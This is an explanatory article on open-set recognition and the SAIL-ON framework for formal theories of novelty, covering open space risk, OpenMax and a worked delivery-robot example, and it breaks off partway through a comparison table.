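# From Open-Set Recognition to a Formal Theory of Novelty for Artificial Agents

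## From closed-set classifiers to agents in an open world

In artificial intelligence, a novelty is something that a system's past experience did not prepare it for, such as an animal missing from its training pictures, a stronger pull of gravity, or a board game whose rules change halfway through. Researchers have studied special cases for decades, under names such as anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition. One line of this work, which set out to define novelty exactly, began in 2013, when a group that included the computer scientists Walter Scheirer and Terrance Boult described mathematically the risk an image classifier faces when it meets a kind of object absent from its training. In 2020 Boult, Scheirer and a larger team, funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), published a framework meant to define novelty for any artificial agent, whether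 it sorts photographs or balances a pole.

### The closed-set assumption

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it one label from a fixed list of classes (lion, hyena, buffalo). Developers collect photographs that people have labelled, the training data, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program until its labels mostly match the ones people gave. This way, nobody has to write rules for telling a lion from a hyena. The developers then test the program on photographs kept out of training, the test data, and report how often it is right.

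The program converts each photograph into a list of numbers, called its features, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Photographs of the same species tend to fall close together, and training amounts to drawing boundaries between the clusters.

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues observed in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013) that almost all recognition experiments in computer vision had relied on the closed-set assumption that every class in the test data also appeared in training. Under that assumption, a classifier never needs to answer "none of these", and many classifiers cannot. They divide the whole feature space among the known classes, including the vast regions that contain no training examples, so they assign every input to a known class.

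Scheirer and colleagues illustrate the failure with a dog classifier trained on pictures of dogs, frogs and birds. It uses a support vector machine, a standard algorithm that places a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Everything on the dogs' side of the boundary is labelled "dog", however far it is from any dog in the training data, so a raccoon that falls on that side is labelled a dog. The algorithm separates the classes it was trained on, but there is no evidence about dogs in most of the region it labels "dog". The 2013 paper formalizes this problem as open space risk, a quantity to minimize. The next section covers the mathematics.

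Many ecologists face the raccoon problem when they sort photographs from motion-triggered cameras with models such as SpeciesNet, which was trained on more than 60 million images of about 2,000 species. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues, 2025) points out that SpeciesNet and similar models assign unknown species to known ones, and do so overconfidently. To avoid this with a closed-set classifier, researchers would have to train it on every species in a region.

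*Learning and the Unknown*, a 2019 survey by Boult and colleagues, argues that rejecting low-confidence inputs or adding a catch-all class for "everything else" is not enough to handle unknown inputs, because "uncertain is not unknown". Low confidence typically arises near a boundary between two known classes, as with a blurred picture that could be a wolf or a dog. An unknown animal may instead fall deep inside the region assigned to one class and receive a confident label. A catch-all class also falls short because developers can fill it only with examples they thought to collect. The problem persists in deep neural networks. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) notes that one can easily generate images that no person would take for any particular object but that a network labels with high confidence, and attributes this to the network having to choose among its known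 classes.

How much this matters depends on how closely the unknown thing resembles a known one. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this on insect photographs. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen unknown specimen as stranger than a randomly chosen known one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. A classifier trained only on the known species scored 96.7% when the unknowns were not moths, and 92.9% when they were local species that can share wing shapes, textures and colors with the known ones. Extra training on neighboring species raised the lower score to 95.8%, but the remaining errors are concentrated among the look-alikes, which a naturalist would most want the system to set aside.

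A model can also make the opposite mistake and reject an input it should classify. Huo and colleagues give the example of a model trained on daylight photographs that receives infrared pictures taken at night. The pictures look very different from the training data, but the animals in them are species the model should name. An input should therefore count as unknown only if it differs from the training data in a way that matters to the task.

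According to *TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark for species discovery, newer models that connect pictures with text are not inherently open-set either, because they work from limited query sets. Although these models have learned from internet-scale collections, one that matches a photograph against a list of names can only return a name on the list.

### From recognizing to acting

Rejecting an unknown input leaves the question of what to do with it afterwards. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) extended the problem to open-world recognition, in which a system learns new classes over time. The system first labels an input either as a known class or as unknown. People then collect and name the unknowns, and once there are enough examples of a new class, the system adds it to its list without retraining from scratch. At the time, training a neural network on a thousand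 categories took five or six days, and an operational system could not repeat that whenever a new category turned up. Bendale and Boult hoped that machines would eventually carry out every step, but in their version humans supplied the labels.

Still, an open-world classifier only sorts its inputs. In AI, an agent has a task, senses its surroundings (its environment, or world), chooses actions that change those surroundings, and then senses again. An agent therefore has to continue from the situation its mistakes produce, whereas a classifier that mistakes a raccoon for a dog gets the same next photograph it would have got anyway.

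CartPole, a standard exercise, is a small example with all these parts. The agent must keep a pole hinged on a cart from falling by pushing the cart left or right. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a version in which the simulated world includes the strength of gravity, the mass of the cart, the length of the pole, a fixed force for each push, and several other quantities, and advances in steps of 0.02 seconds. The agent receives only four numbers per step: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The agent fails if the pole tips more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the center.

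If the experimenters now raise gravity or add a steady sideways force on the cart, no new object appears, and any single reading of the four numbers could have come from the old world. The change is in how one reading follows from the last after a push. Open-set recognition can't describe this, because there is no unknown class to reject. Boult and colleagues nevertheless cover classifiers and agents in one theory, by treating the classifier as an agent whose action is to report its result.

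### SAIL-ON and its definition of novelty

The push to join the two came from a DARPA funding program, Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), announced on February 14, 2019. In the announcement, *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), program manager Ted Senator asked readers to imagine the rules of chess changing in the middle of a game. The board might grow, rooks might start to move like bishops, or the aim might become capturing all the opponent's pawns. He wanted a system that would first recognize that the world had changed, then characterize the change, adapt its response, and update its model of the world.

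Senator thought it impractical to collect enough data to make such a system unnecessary for military vehicles that travel off-road in hostile places. He contrasted them with self-driving cars, whose developers had collected tens of millions of miles of driving, including rare events. The agency also required agents to start reacting as soon as the novelty appeared, without going offline to retrain, according to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025), which describes the Monopoly simulator that Kejriwal and Thomas built for the program.

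DARPA issued its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), on March 15, 2019. In it, DARPA credited open-set techniques with finding new classes at reasonable accuracy, but only in well-defined tasks, such as noticing letters mixed into a collection of digits or animal species absent from training. It said the techniques did not apply to changes in environment, task, context or goals while a system was running. DARPA therefore defined novel situations much more broadly, as those that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions".

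An explicit assumption is written into the system, such as the eight-by-eight board in a chess program. An implicit assumption follows from how the system works, without anybody having stated it. The closed-set assumption is usually implicit. A classifier that must divide its confidence among ten known classes relies on the assumption that every picture shows one of the ten. A picture of an unknown species violates that assumption, so open-set recognition becomes a special case of the novelty problem for agents, alongside heavier gravity and pawn-capturing chess.

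Kejriwal and Thomas call the definition good but note that it covers a very broad space of novelties. Their Monopoly examples show why this breadth is also a weakness. On the American board, Boardwalk and Park Place are the only two blue properties, and a player must own both before building houses on either. If Boardwalk alone is repainted lime green, a color found nowhere else on the board, it becomes its own group, and whoever buys it can build at once. If both are repainted lime green, the game plays exactly as before. Each repainting violates an assumption about color, and the definition gives no way to rank one above the other.

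It is also unclear whose assumptions count. DARPA refers in one passage to assumptions about the environment in general, and in another to assumptions in the agent's model of the external world. These can differ. A developer may assume steady lighting while the agent has no representation of lighting, and it is not obvious that such an agent assumes anything about it.

The program had to define these points precisely because of how DARPA had organized it. The agency complained that in earlier research the people who built a solution also invented the novelties that tested it, so it gave the two jobs to separate teams. Some teams would each write software to generate novelties in one domain, such as a board game or an image-recognition task. Others would build agents, which DARPA would evaluate in several domains. Results from Monopoly had to be comparable with results from photographs, so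 the teams needed a common account of what a novelty was and how hard it was to handle. DARPA offered a prototype ranking of novelty types, invited corrections to it, and made "an accurate and accepted theory of novelty" an explicit goal of the planned 42 months.

Contracts followed, and Kitware (2020), a computer-vision company, announced its own that April. The researchers soon found that they lacked a common language. Boult and colleagues write that they had seen at first hand the difficulties caused by ill-specified novelty problems and inconsistent terms, after decades of work and thousands of papers on novelty, anomalies and unknown classes. Part of the reason is that the domains differ. Image recognition has many examples, so novelty can be treated statistically. Kejriwal and Thomas note that in a board game observations are few and discrete, and the change is more often structural,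 such as a third die or a new kind of building.

The team responded with a unifying framework, first released in December 2020. A version for AAAI, a large general AI conference, followed in May 2021 as Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*. The framework replaces SAIL-ON's assumptions with a record of what the agent has met so far, which is easier to write down, and counts as novel whatever is sufficiently unlike that record. SAIL-ON's Novelty Working Group, set up to develop workable theories of novelty, then applied the framework to domains from CartPole to handwriting in a book edited by Boult and Scheirer (2024), *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*. DARPA has since closed the program and no longer maintains its page, *SAIL-ON*. But in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, a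 2024 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues still call for machines that detect, characterize and adapt to structurally unexpected changes.

Boult and colleagues open their paper with cases on which intuitions divide. A change may be noticeable but leave the agent's performance untouched, or it may ruin performance without reaching the sensors. A random sensor error may also put the agent into a state it has never been in, even though the world hasn't changed. A definition of novelty has to classify each case as novel or not, and it has to work in domains that seem to have little in common. An unknown moth is a point in feature space, heavier gravity changes how one moment leads to the next, and a new way for rooks to move changes what the game allows.

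## Open space risk and unknown classes

The dog classifier in the raccoon example fails because it labels a large region "dog" even though the region contains no evidence about dogs. Scheirer and colleagues expressed this problem as a quantity that a learning algorithm can try to minimize. They treat one class at a time as positive and all others as negative. A recognition function f returns 1 for a point x in feature space if it recognizes the class there, and 0 otherwise.

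### A ratio of volumes

Ideally, developers would choose the f with the smallest expected error, which weights the penalty for each possible mistake by how often that mistake would occur. They can't compute this error because the true frequency of every combination of features and class is unknown, so they use the error over the training data, called the empirical risk. Scheirer and colleagues note that developers also know where the positive training examples lie, and argue that there is no good basis for assigning the class label far from known data, in what they call open space.

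To put a number on the risk, they use the principle of indifference, an old rule that gives equal probability to possibilities nobody has reason to tell apart. Every label is then equally likely everywhere in open space, and the risk of a positive label grows with the volume it covers. But a constant probability spread over an infinite space can't add up to 1, so they limit attention to a large ball S that contains the positive training examples and the open space O. Open space risk is then

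```
R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx
```

Since f is always 1 or 0, each integral is a volume. The denominator is the volume of the whole region where f is 1, the positive region, and the numerator is the volume of the part in open space. The ratio is 0 if the whole positive region lies near the data, and close to 1 if almost none of it does. Scheirer and colleagues present this as one of several possible definitions. It leaves out how serious different mistakes are and how frequent different classes are, because including them would require assumptions about unseen classes.

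The earlier definition of open space did not specify how far a point must be from the training examples to count as "far." Bendale and Boult specified this in their 2015 paper on open-world recognition. They place a ball of radius r around every positive training example and define open space as the part of S outside all these balls.

Suppose there is only one feature, so feature space is a line, and let S be the interval from -10 to 10. The positive training examples lie at 1 and 2, and r is 1. The balls around them are the intervals from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3, so everything between 0 and 3 counts as near and the remaining 17 units of S are open space.

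| Region labelled positive | Length | Open part | Open space risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and above | 10 | 7 | 7/10 |
| 0 to 4 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0 to 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

All three rules classify both training examples correctly, so they have the same empirical risk, but their open space risks differ. This comparison depends on r. When r is 2, the near region runs from -1 to 4, and the second rule's open space risk drops from 1/4 to 0.

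The verdict also depends on which functions the algorithm can choose from. In one dimension, a linear classifier picks a cut-off and labels everything on one side positive. If it labels the upper side positive, no cut-off brings the risk below 7/10. Raising the cut-off to 2 increases the risk to 7/8 because it removes only near space, and it also excludes a training example. If S ran from -100 to 100, the first rule would have a risk of 97/100.

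Scheirer and colleagues derive the general version for a classifier that labels everything on one side of a plane. If the training data fit in a ball of radius r_y and S is a ball of radius r_o, the risk is roughly 1 - (r_y/r_o)^d, where d is the number of features. One of their experiments used 3,780 features, and with that many, the risk is within a trillionth of 1 even when S is only 1% wider than the ball around the data.

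### Balancing the two risks

Keeping open space risk low is easy for a classifier that rejects nearly everything, so Scheirer and colleagues define open-set recognition as a balance. The task is to find the f, within some family H of allowed functions, that minimizes

```
R_O(f) + λ_r · R_E(f(V ∪ K))
```

R_E is the empirical risk, V the positive training examples, K the negative examples from other known classes, and λ_r a constant that sets the weight of training errors. Developers can also add hard limits on either kind of training error. A face-recognition lock, for instance, might need a cap on how often it accepts the wrong person. The formula contains no term for the unknown classes, which appear only in testing.

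In *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018), Geng, Huang and Chen sort classes by what is available in training. Known knowns have labelled examples. Known unknowns are labelled negatives, such as background pictures, that need not form meaningful classes. Unknown knowns have no examples but have a description, as when someone has only heard that a zebra is a striped horse. Unknown unknowns have neither examples nor a description, and these are the classes that open-set recognition must reject.

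Minimizing the two terms doesn't by itself ensure generalization. On the line, a rule that labels only tiny intervals around 1 and 2 has no open space risk and no training errors, yet it rejects a new dog at 1.5. Whether a classifier generalizes depends on the family H and any further penalties.

Scheirer and colleagues' algorithm, the 1-vs-set machine, includes such a penalty. It adds a second plane parallel to the one a support vector machine finds, and labels only the slab between the two as positive. Let t be the distance between the planes divided by the width needed to hold all the positive training data. The main part of the risk term is t + 1/t, where t penalizes a slab that is too wide and 1/t penalizes one that is too narrow. The sum is smallest at t = 1, when the slab is just wide enough to hold the data. Training errors and optional settings then shift the planes.

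This term replaces the ratio of volumes, which the authors thought too coarse to compare slabs. They argue that a slab's open space risk goes to zero as S grows. That holds if one divides by the volume of the whole ball, but their formula divides by the volume labelled positive. Under that formula, with two or more features, a slab's risk tends to 1, because the second plane bounds the slab in only one direction. The slab extends without limit in the others, so most of it is far from any training example.

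### Measuring how open a problem is

A test of open-set recognition has to include classes that were absent from training. The experimenters know these classes and hold them back. To express how many are missing, Scheirer and colleagues define

```
openness = 1 - √( 2 · training classes / (testing classes + target classes) )
```

where the target classes are those the system must identify. In their face test, the system learned 12 people. When only those 12 appeared in testing, openness was 0. With 30 people in the test it was 24%, and with 94 it was 52%. In the closed version, the 1-vs-set machine and an ordinary linear support vector machine did about equally well, and as openness rose a large gap opened in favor of the 1-vs-set machine.

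Geng and colleagues found a flaw in the openness formula. With 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 testing classes, it gives about -5%, although five of the classes in the test are unknown. They replace the number of target classes with the number of training classes, which gives 11%. The two versions agree whenever the system must identify every class it was trained on, as in the face test. Both depend only on the number of classes, not on how similar they are, so a test with look-alike moths has the same openness as one with the same number of beetles, although the look-alikes are harder to reject.

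Open tests also need a score other than accuracy. Scheirer and colleagues describe a classifier that finds only one of 100 positive examples but correctly rejects 100,000 negatives, which gives it an accuracy of 99.9%. They use the F-measure instead, which combines precision (the share of positive labels that are right) with recall (the share of positive examples found).

### Uncertain inputs and unknown inputs

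Classifiers with a reject option are older than open-set recognition. They decline to answer when their confidence is low, to avoid mistaking one known class for another. Geng and colleagues stress that this still relies on the closed-set assumption. Such a classifier can still give an unknown input a confident label.

A nearest-class-mean classifier represents each class by the average of its training examples and favors the class whose average is closest. A common way to turn the distances into probabilities, called softmax, gives each class a score that shrinks exponentially with half the squared distance, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. If two classes have means at 1.5 and -1.5 on a line, the probability of the first class at point x is 1/(1 + e^(-3x)). This probability is 50% at 0 (halfway between the means), 98.9% at the first class's mean, and 99.99999999999%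 at 10, far from all the data.

A rule that rejects anything below 90% confidence therefore rejects the points between about -0.73 and 0.73 and accepts everything else, however far out. It rejects inputs that could belong to either class but accepts distant ones that probably belong to neither. Bendale and Boult attribute this to dividing by the total, which assumes that the known classes are the only ones. They also note that adding a class changes every probability.

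Real networks behave the same way on fooling images, which researchers construct to raise a network's score for one class. In one example from Bendale and Boult's 2016 paper on deep networks, the network gave the hammerhead shark class a probability of 57% for a real image and 98% for a fooling image, so no confidence threshold could reject the fooling image while accepting the real one.

### Scores that fall off with distance

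One remedy is to make the score drop as a point moves away from the data. In *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (2014), Scheirer, Jain and Boult call such a score a compact abating probability. "Abating" means that the probability of class membership falls from the known data toward open space. "Compact" here effectively means that the labelled region is bounded in all directions, unlike a slab. They prove that a cut-off on such a score confines the positive labels to a limited region and thereby limits open space risk. A strict enough cut-off brings the risk to zero. The result covers curved boundaries and several classes at once, whereas the 1-vs-set machine was linear and handled one class at a time.

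Their algorithm, the W-SVM, combines two kinds of support vector machine, one trained on the positive class alone and one trained on positives against negatives. It converts their scores into probabilities with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest or smallest values in a sample. This theory is relevant because the boundary of a class depends on its most unusual members. Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015) continued this work with the Extreme Value Machine, which selects certain training points in each class and assigns a probability of membership that decreases with distance from them.

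Bendale and Boult judged that these support vector machines and their class-by-class calibration did not scale to many categories and were hard to update. For open-world recognition, they wanted a classifier that could add a new class with little computation.

### Learning new classes

In Bendale and Boult's formal definition of open-world recognition, each known class has its own recognition function, which must manage open space risk. A novelty detector uses these functions' outputs to decide whether an input is unknown. After people sort the unknown inputs into new classes, an incremental learning function adds a recognition function for each one.

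Their example of such a system, the Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm, modifies nearest-class-mean classification. A class's score is highest at its mean and falls linearly to zero at distance τ. If an input lies farther than τ from every mean, the algorithm labels it unknown. To add a class, the algorithm computes one more mean. On the line, the positive mean is 1.5. With τ at 1.5, the algorithm labels the region from 0 to 3 positive, and the open space risk is 0. With τ at 2.5, the region runs from -1 to 4 and the risk is 2/5.

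The score also includes a constant that, according to Bendale and Boult, makes it integrate to 1 like a probability. With m features it actually integrates to 1/(m+1). The error doesn't affect any decision, because all the classes share the constant.

Bendale and Boult prove that a sum of compact abating scores with non-negative weights has a threshold that keeps open space risk at or below any chosen level, including zero. A second theorem extends this result to linearly transformed features, which they need because their classifier measures distance after a learned projection. A projection onto fewer dimensions drops some directions, so a point far from the data in a dropped direction can land on top of the data. They therefore warn that a small risk in the projected space may correspond to a risk in the original space that grows exponentially with the number of dropped dimensions.

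The first theorem also has limited practical use. It guarantees that a safe cut-off exists, but the authors note that a classifier using that cut-off may hardly generalize. In the experiments, they held out some known classes to stand in for unknown ones, then chose the τ that optimized the F-measure while keeping recall at 90% or more. This is sensible, but it doesn't keep open space risk below any particular level.

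The main test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With 500 categories known and another 500 appearing only in testing, Nearest Non-Outlier improved on plain nearest-class-mean classification by almost 74%. The plain version cannot label a picture "unknown", so it got every picture from the 500 unknown categories wrong. The two performed similarly when the test contained no unknown categories.

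### OpenMax

Deep networks usually end with a softmax step, as in the calculation above. The layer before it produces one score per class, or 1,000 scores for a network trained on ImageNet's categories. Bendale and Boult treat this list of scores, the activation vector, as a point in space. They reason that a picture of a great white shark should produce a characteristic pattern, with high scores for other sharks, somewhat raised scores for whales and low scores for baseballs. A fooling image may have a high score for "shark" but the wrong pattern across the other 999 classes.

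The OpenMax method first computes the mean activation vector of each class, using only the training pictures that the network classified correctly. It measures how far those pictures lie from their class mean and fits a Weibull distribution, from extreme value theory, to the largest distances (20 per class in the experiments). This distribution gives the probability that an input at a given distance is an outlier for that class. When a new picture arrives, OpenMax takes the highest-scoring classes, for instance the top ten, and reduces each score according to this probability, with the largest reductions for the top-ranked classes. The sum of these reductions becomes the score of a new class, "unknown". Softmax then runs over the 1,000 original classes plus "unknown".

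The printed algorithm contains an error. Its formula multiplies by e^(-(distance/λ)^κ), where λ and κ are the parameters of the fitted Weibull curve. This term shrinks with distance, so the formula would remove the most from inputs closest to the mean. The accompanying text describes the Weibull probability, which is 1 minus this term and grows with distance, so that must be the intended version.

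OpenMax rejects a picture if "unknown" gets the highest probability or if the highest probability falls below a threshold. The second test, for uncertain inputs, is necessary because a fish that closely resembles a known shark can produce nearly the same pattern as the shark, only weaker.

Bendale and Boult prove that a cut-off on the OpenMax probability manages open space risk, as measured in the space of activation vectors. An ordinary softmax network lacks this property, because the top class's probability keeps rising with its score, however odd the rest of the activation pattern becomes. The proof doesn't cover distances between the images themselves. Adversarial images, which attackers alter almost invisibly to change the label, lie very close to a training image in pixels. OpenMax rejected a hammerhead altered to be labeled a "scuba diver", because the two classes have different activation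 patterns, but Bendale and Boult expect it to miss a hammerhead altered to be labeled a great white, whose pattern is similar.

"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" tested OpenMax on AlexNet, a network that picks the right category for about 57% of ImageNet pictures. The test set had 50,000 pictures from the known categories, 15,000 from categories AlexNet was not trained on, and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 9,847 more pictures correctly than the unmodified network, or 12.3% of the test set. It handled 3,450 more, or 4.3%, than a softmax network that rejected low-confidence answers at the best threshold. OpenMax's F-measure was 0.595, against 0.407 for a 1-vs-set machine trained on the same activation scores.

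These results are now mainly of historical interest, since later networks are far more accurate than AlexNet. Even at the time, OpenMax was only modestly better than simple thresholding. If the unmodified network got about 28,500 of the known pictures right and none of the others, OpenMax was right on about 48% of the test pictures.

### What the formalism leaves out

The definitions from 2013 to 2016 cover only one kind of novelty, unknown classes. Every test input belongs to the class of interest, another known class or an unknown class. Labelling an infrared photograph of a dog "dog" is correct, but if the photograph lies far from the daylight ones, the label adds to open space risk just as labelling a raccoon "dog" would. The formalism cannot record that the picture is unusual but the animal is familiar.

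Open space risk does not account for an agent's actions. Under heavier gravity, a CartPole agent's readings can all stay within the range of its training data, so its open space risk could be zero while the pole falls over. The volume of open space is also a poor guide to harm, because even a small region can contain a serious mistake, such as classifying a poisonous mushroom as the edible one it resembles.

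The definitions also take the feature space as given, although distances, balls and volumes all depend on it. Bendale and Boult remarked in 2016 that the original definition does not specify the space or how to measure distance in it. Their own theorem holds for the activation vectors of whichever network the developer uses. If that network maps raccoons and dogs to the same point, no cut-off can separate them, and deep networks trained only to tell known classes apart often come close to doing this. In their 2020 framework, Boult and colleagues made the measure of difference an explicit choice for each task and applied it separately to the world and to the agent's observations.

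## The parts of a theory of novelty

Boult and colleagues list what a researcher has to specify before "novelty" has a definite meaning for a given agent and task, rather than proposing a single finished definition. The list includes a measure of difference, what the world can be like, what reaches the agent's sensors, and what the agent has met so far. They call the completed list a theory of novelty, which lets one work out whether any situation is novel.

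For example, a small wheeled robot might carry parcels along a town's sidewalks, steering by camera. Its task would be to bring each parcel to the right door without hitting anyone.

### From the street to the wheels

A world state, w_t, is a list of numbers that describes the situation at time t. For the robot, the list might contain its position, the positions of pedestrians and curbs, the light, the weight of the parcel and the grip of the pavement. The world space W is the set of states the researcher allows, and the researcher can restrict it to the streets the robot uses, or even to a finite set of objects and relations. If the list has no entry for grip, an icy street and a dry one can be the same world state, and the ice can't count as novel.

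The robot receives only an observation x_t, here a camera picture, which the perceptual operator P produces from the world state w_t. P includes the lens, the image sensor and any software that crops or compresses the picture before the robot's own program gets it. Boult and colleagues count all of this as external to the agent. The picture leaves out much of the world state. It may not show black ice, and it won't show a cyclist behind a parked van.

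P can also change, because dirt settles on lenses and owners replace cameras. In the preprint, Boult and colleagues make P a function of time. In the AAAI version, they store the sensor settings in the world state instead, so a dirty lens counts as a change in the world even if nothing on the street has changed.

The theory represents both the world and the observation as lists of real numbers, and requires the world's list to be at least as long as the observation's. This is meant to keep the presentation simple, but it fits cameras awkwardly. A color picture of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers, so describing the street it shows in a few hundred numbers would break the rule. The researcher would have to describe the street in far more detail, or treat a short list of features as the observation instead of the picture.

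The agent has an internal state s_t, drawn from the agent state space S. For the robot, this could be its estimate of where it is, its planned route and whether it still has the parcel. The state recognition function f_t takes the new picture and the previous internal state, and returns a new internal state and an action a_t. The transition function T then gives the next world state:

```
x_t = P(w_t)
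(s_t, a_t) = f_t(x_t, s_{t-1})
w_{t+1} = T(w_t, a_t)
```

The function f_t has a subscript because a learning agent can change how it responds. The agent may have a subset N of internal states, one of which it enters when it determines that the world is novel. The robot might have a state called "unfamiliar" in which it stops and calls a human operator. N can be empty, in which case the robot has no way to flag novelty.

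T can be random, since the same turn of the wheels doesn't always move the robot by the same amount. Boult and colleagues also warn that many real worlds change in ways outside everyone's assumptions, including those of the oracle, an idealized evaluator who knows the true state of the world. In that case the last line of the loop may be false. For example, a transition function written in summer may not describe what the wheels do in snow, and a theory of novelty has to handle such situations.

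### A record outside the robot's memory

The experience tensor, E_t, records all world states up to and including time t. (A tensor is an array of numbers, and time is one of its dimensions here.) Boult and colleagues stress that this record "is not about what the agent 'remembers'". The robot receives only pictures, not world states, and only the oracle can read the record.

Suppose the robot drives through a street market in April and again in October, but its disk holds only the last 30 days of pictures. If novelty were relative to memory, the market would be novel both times. Novelty would then depend on the size of the disk, and wiping the disk would make the whole town novel. With an external record, the market is familiar in October, so the evaluator can count it as a mistake if the robot reacts as if the market were new.

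Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2022), in *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World*, apply the framework to programs that recognize human activities in video. They point out that a real system may keep its past observations in a buffer of limited size. States that drop out of the buffer then count as novel when they return, although the experimenter may know that they have occurred before.

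*Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) ties novelty to what the agent knows. An object can be novel to one agent and familiar to another because each has only partial knowledge of the world. Novelty in the framework is also relative to an agent, since robots in two different towns build up different records. But if an agent has met something and failed to retain it, that thing is novel on the knowledge-based account and not on the framework's. The knowledge-based account is more natural for a designer who wants the robot to notice gaps in its own knowledge, while an evaluator who has to give several robots the same test needs the framework's external record.

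The record is easy to keep in a simulator, which can log every variable, but on a real street nobody has the true world states. Prijatelj and colleagues acknowledge this for video, writing that the world's dissimilarity and regret functions are never truly known. They approximate these functions with human labels of the videos.

The two versions of the paper also differ on which record to use. The preprint compares a state with the record up to and including time t, which contains the current state, so that state would always match itself and nothing could be novel on arrival. The AAAI version avoids this by using E_{t-1}.

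### Dissimilarity and regret

Two dissimilarity functions measure how much two world states differ for the purposes of the task. D_w compares the states themselves. D_o first passes both through the perceptual operator, so it measures only differences that reach the sensors. Each returns a nonnegative number and has a threshold, δ_w or δ_o. Roughly, a state is novel if its dissimilarity from everything in the record exceeds the threshold.

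Boult and colleagues avoid the word "distance" because a mathematical distance, or metric, must obey strict rules. They note that human perception and recognition are known to violate these rules, and cite the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Features of similarity* (1977). Each rule causes problems for the robot.

Two streets that differ only in the color of their curtains are different world states, but their dissimilarity should be zero for the task of delivering parcels. A metric would not work here, because it is zero only between a state and itself.

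A metric also gives the same distance between two worlds in both directions. The dissimilarity function the team proposes for CartPole takes the best agent for one world, runs it in another, and measures how wrong its predictions are. Swapping the worlds changes both the agent and the test, so the result can change. For example, a robot trained in a hilly town may predict its movements well in a flat one, because hilly towns have flat stretches, while a robot trained on flat ground may do badly on hills.

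Finally, under a metric, the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. But a person on a mobility scooter resembles both a pedestrian and a small vehicle, while pedestrians and small vehicles hardly resemble each other. If the person on the scooter has dissimilarity 1 to each, and the pedestrian and the vehicle have dissimilarity 5 to each other, the detour through the scooter has length 2 and is shorter than the direct route.

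Giving up these rules can make searches slower. Many fast search methods use the detour rule to skip most comparisons, and without it a computer may have to compare a new state with every state in the record. A researcher who needs the speed can still choose a metric, because every metric is an acceptable dissimilarity function. The function may also depend on the record itself, so a slightly darker picture could count as very different for a robot that has only ever worked at noon.

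The remaining parts are the regret functions, which score an action after the fact by how much worse it turned out than the best available one. World regret, R_w, uses the true world state, and observation regret, R_o, uses what the sensors delivered. A third function, agent regret, uses the agent's own assessment (the AAAI version writes it R_f in the text and R_a in a figure caption). If the robot skids on invisible ice, its world regret may be high, since driving slowly would have been better, but its observation regret may be zero, since no robot with the same pictures would have slowed down. Regret helps sort novelties by how much they matter, but it has no role in deciding whether a state is novel.

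### Why there are infinitely many theories

Suppose the robot has driven on dry pavement with a grip of 0.8 and wet pavement with a grip of 0.6, and now drives onto ice with a grip of 0.1. If D_w is the difference in grip, the ice is 0.5 away from the closest state in the record, so it is novel if the threshold δ_w is 0.3 but not if it is 0.7. If D_w compares only the layout of streets and doors, the ice has a dissimilarity of zero and isn't novel at any threshold.

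The street is the same in these cases and only the theory differs. Boult and colleagues conclude that there are infinitely many theories of novelty for any given task. Varying the threshold δ_w is enough to produce infinitely many, since it can be any positive number, although many of these theories will give the same answer in every case that comes up.

The theory also depends on the task. Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2021), in *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty*, specify its parts for programs that read handwritten pages, where one task is to transcribe the text and another is to identify the writer. A page by an unfamiliar writer that contains only familiar words is novel for identifying the writer but not for transcription. They suggest measuring world regret by the share of wrong characters for transcription and by a score based on the table of confusions between writers for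 identification. They think nobody can construct a universal theory of novelty, partly because each domain needs its own world states, dissimilarity and regret.

However, the framework doesn't help researchers choose among these theories. *SMART-Vision* (2025), a survey of methods for recognizing human actions in video, notes that the framework relies on the dissimilarity function to separate novel from known and gives practitioners no concrete suggestion for what a novel class is. A researcher who builds a theory for the delivery robot therefore still has to decide whether black ice is similar to rain or unlike anything the robot has encountered.

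Later papers have shortened the list. In the 2022 work on human activities, Prijatelj and colleagues describe a "novelty space" with five parts: states, a dissimilarity measure, a regret measure, a record of experience and a transition function. The world, the observations and the program making the predictions each have their own novelty space. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) keeps only states, dissimilarity and recorded observations, and uses functions to connect as many of these smaller spaces as needed. The street, the pictures and the robot's internal state would each have one, and a researcher could add a fourth for a second camera.

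This version has a flaw as printed. Prijatelj and colleagues treat dissimilarity as a measure in the mathematical sense, a function like length or area that assigns a number to a set. The measure of a set of two states is the sum of the measures of each state alone, so if every state has zero dissimilarity from itself, every pair has zero dissimilarity too. The original framework doesn't have this problem because it uses a function of two states.

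### Open-set recognition as a special case

Boult and colleagues treat a classifier's reported class as its action. In the supplement to their handwriting paper, Prijatelj and colleagues add that in image classification the state recognition function could simply be the predicted class. The full mapping in the table is a reconstruction from these remarks and Bendale and Boult's definitions.

| Part of the framework | Open-set recognition |
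|---|---|
| World state | A photograph with its true label |
| Perceptual operator | Removes the label and computes the features |
| Observation | The list of features |
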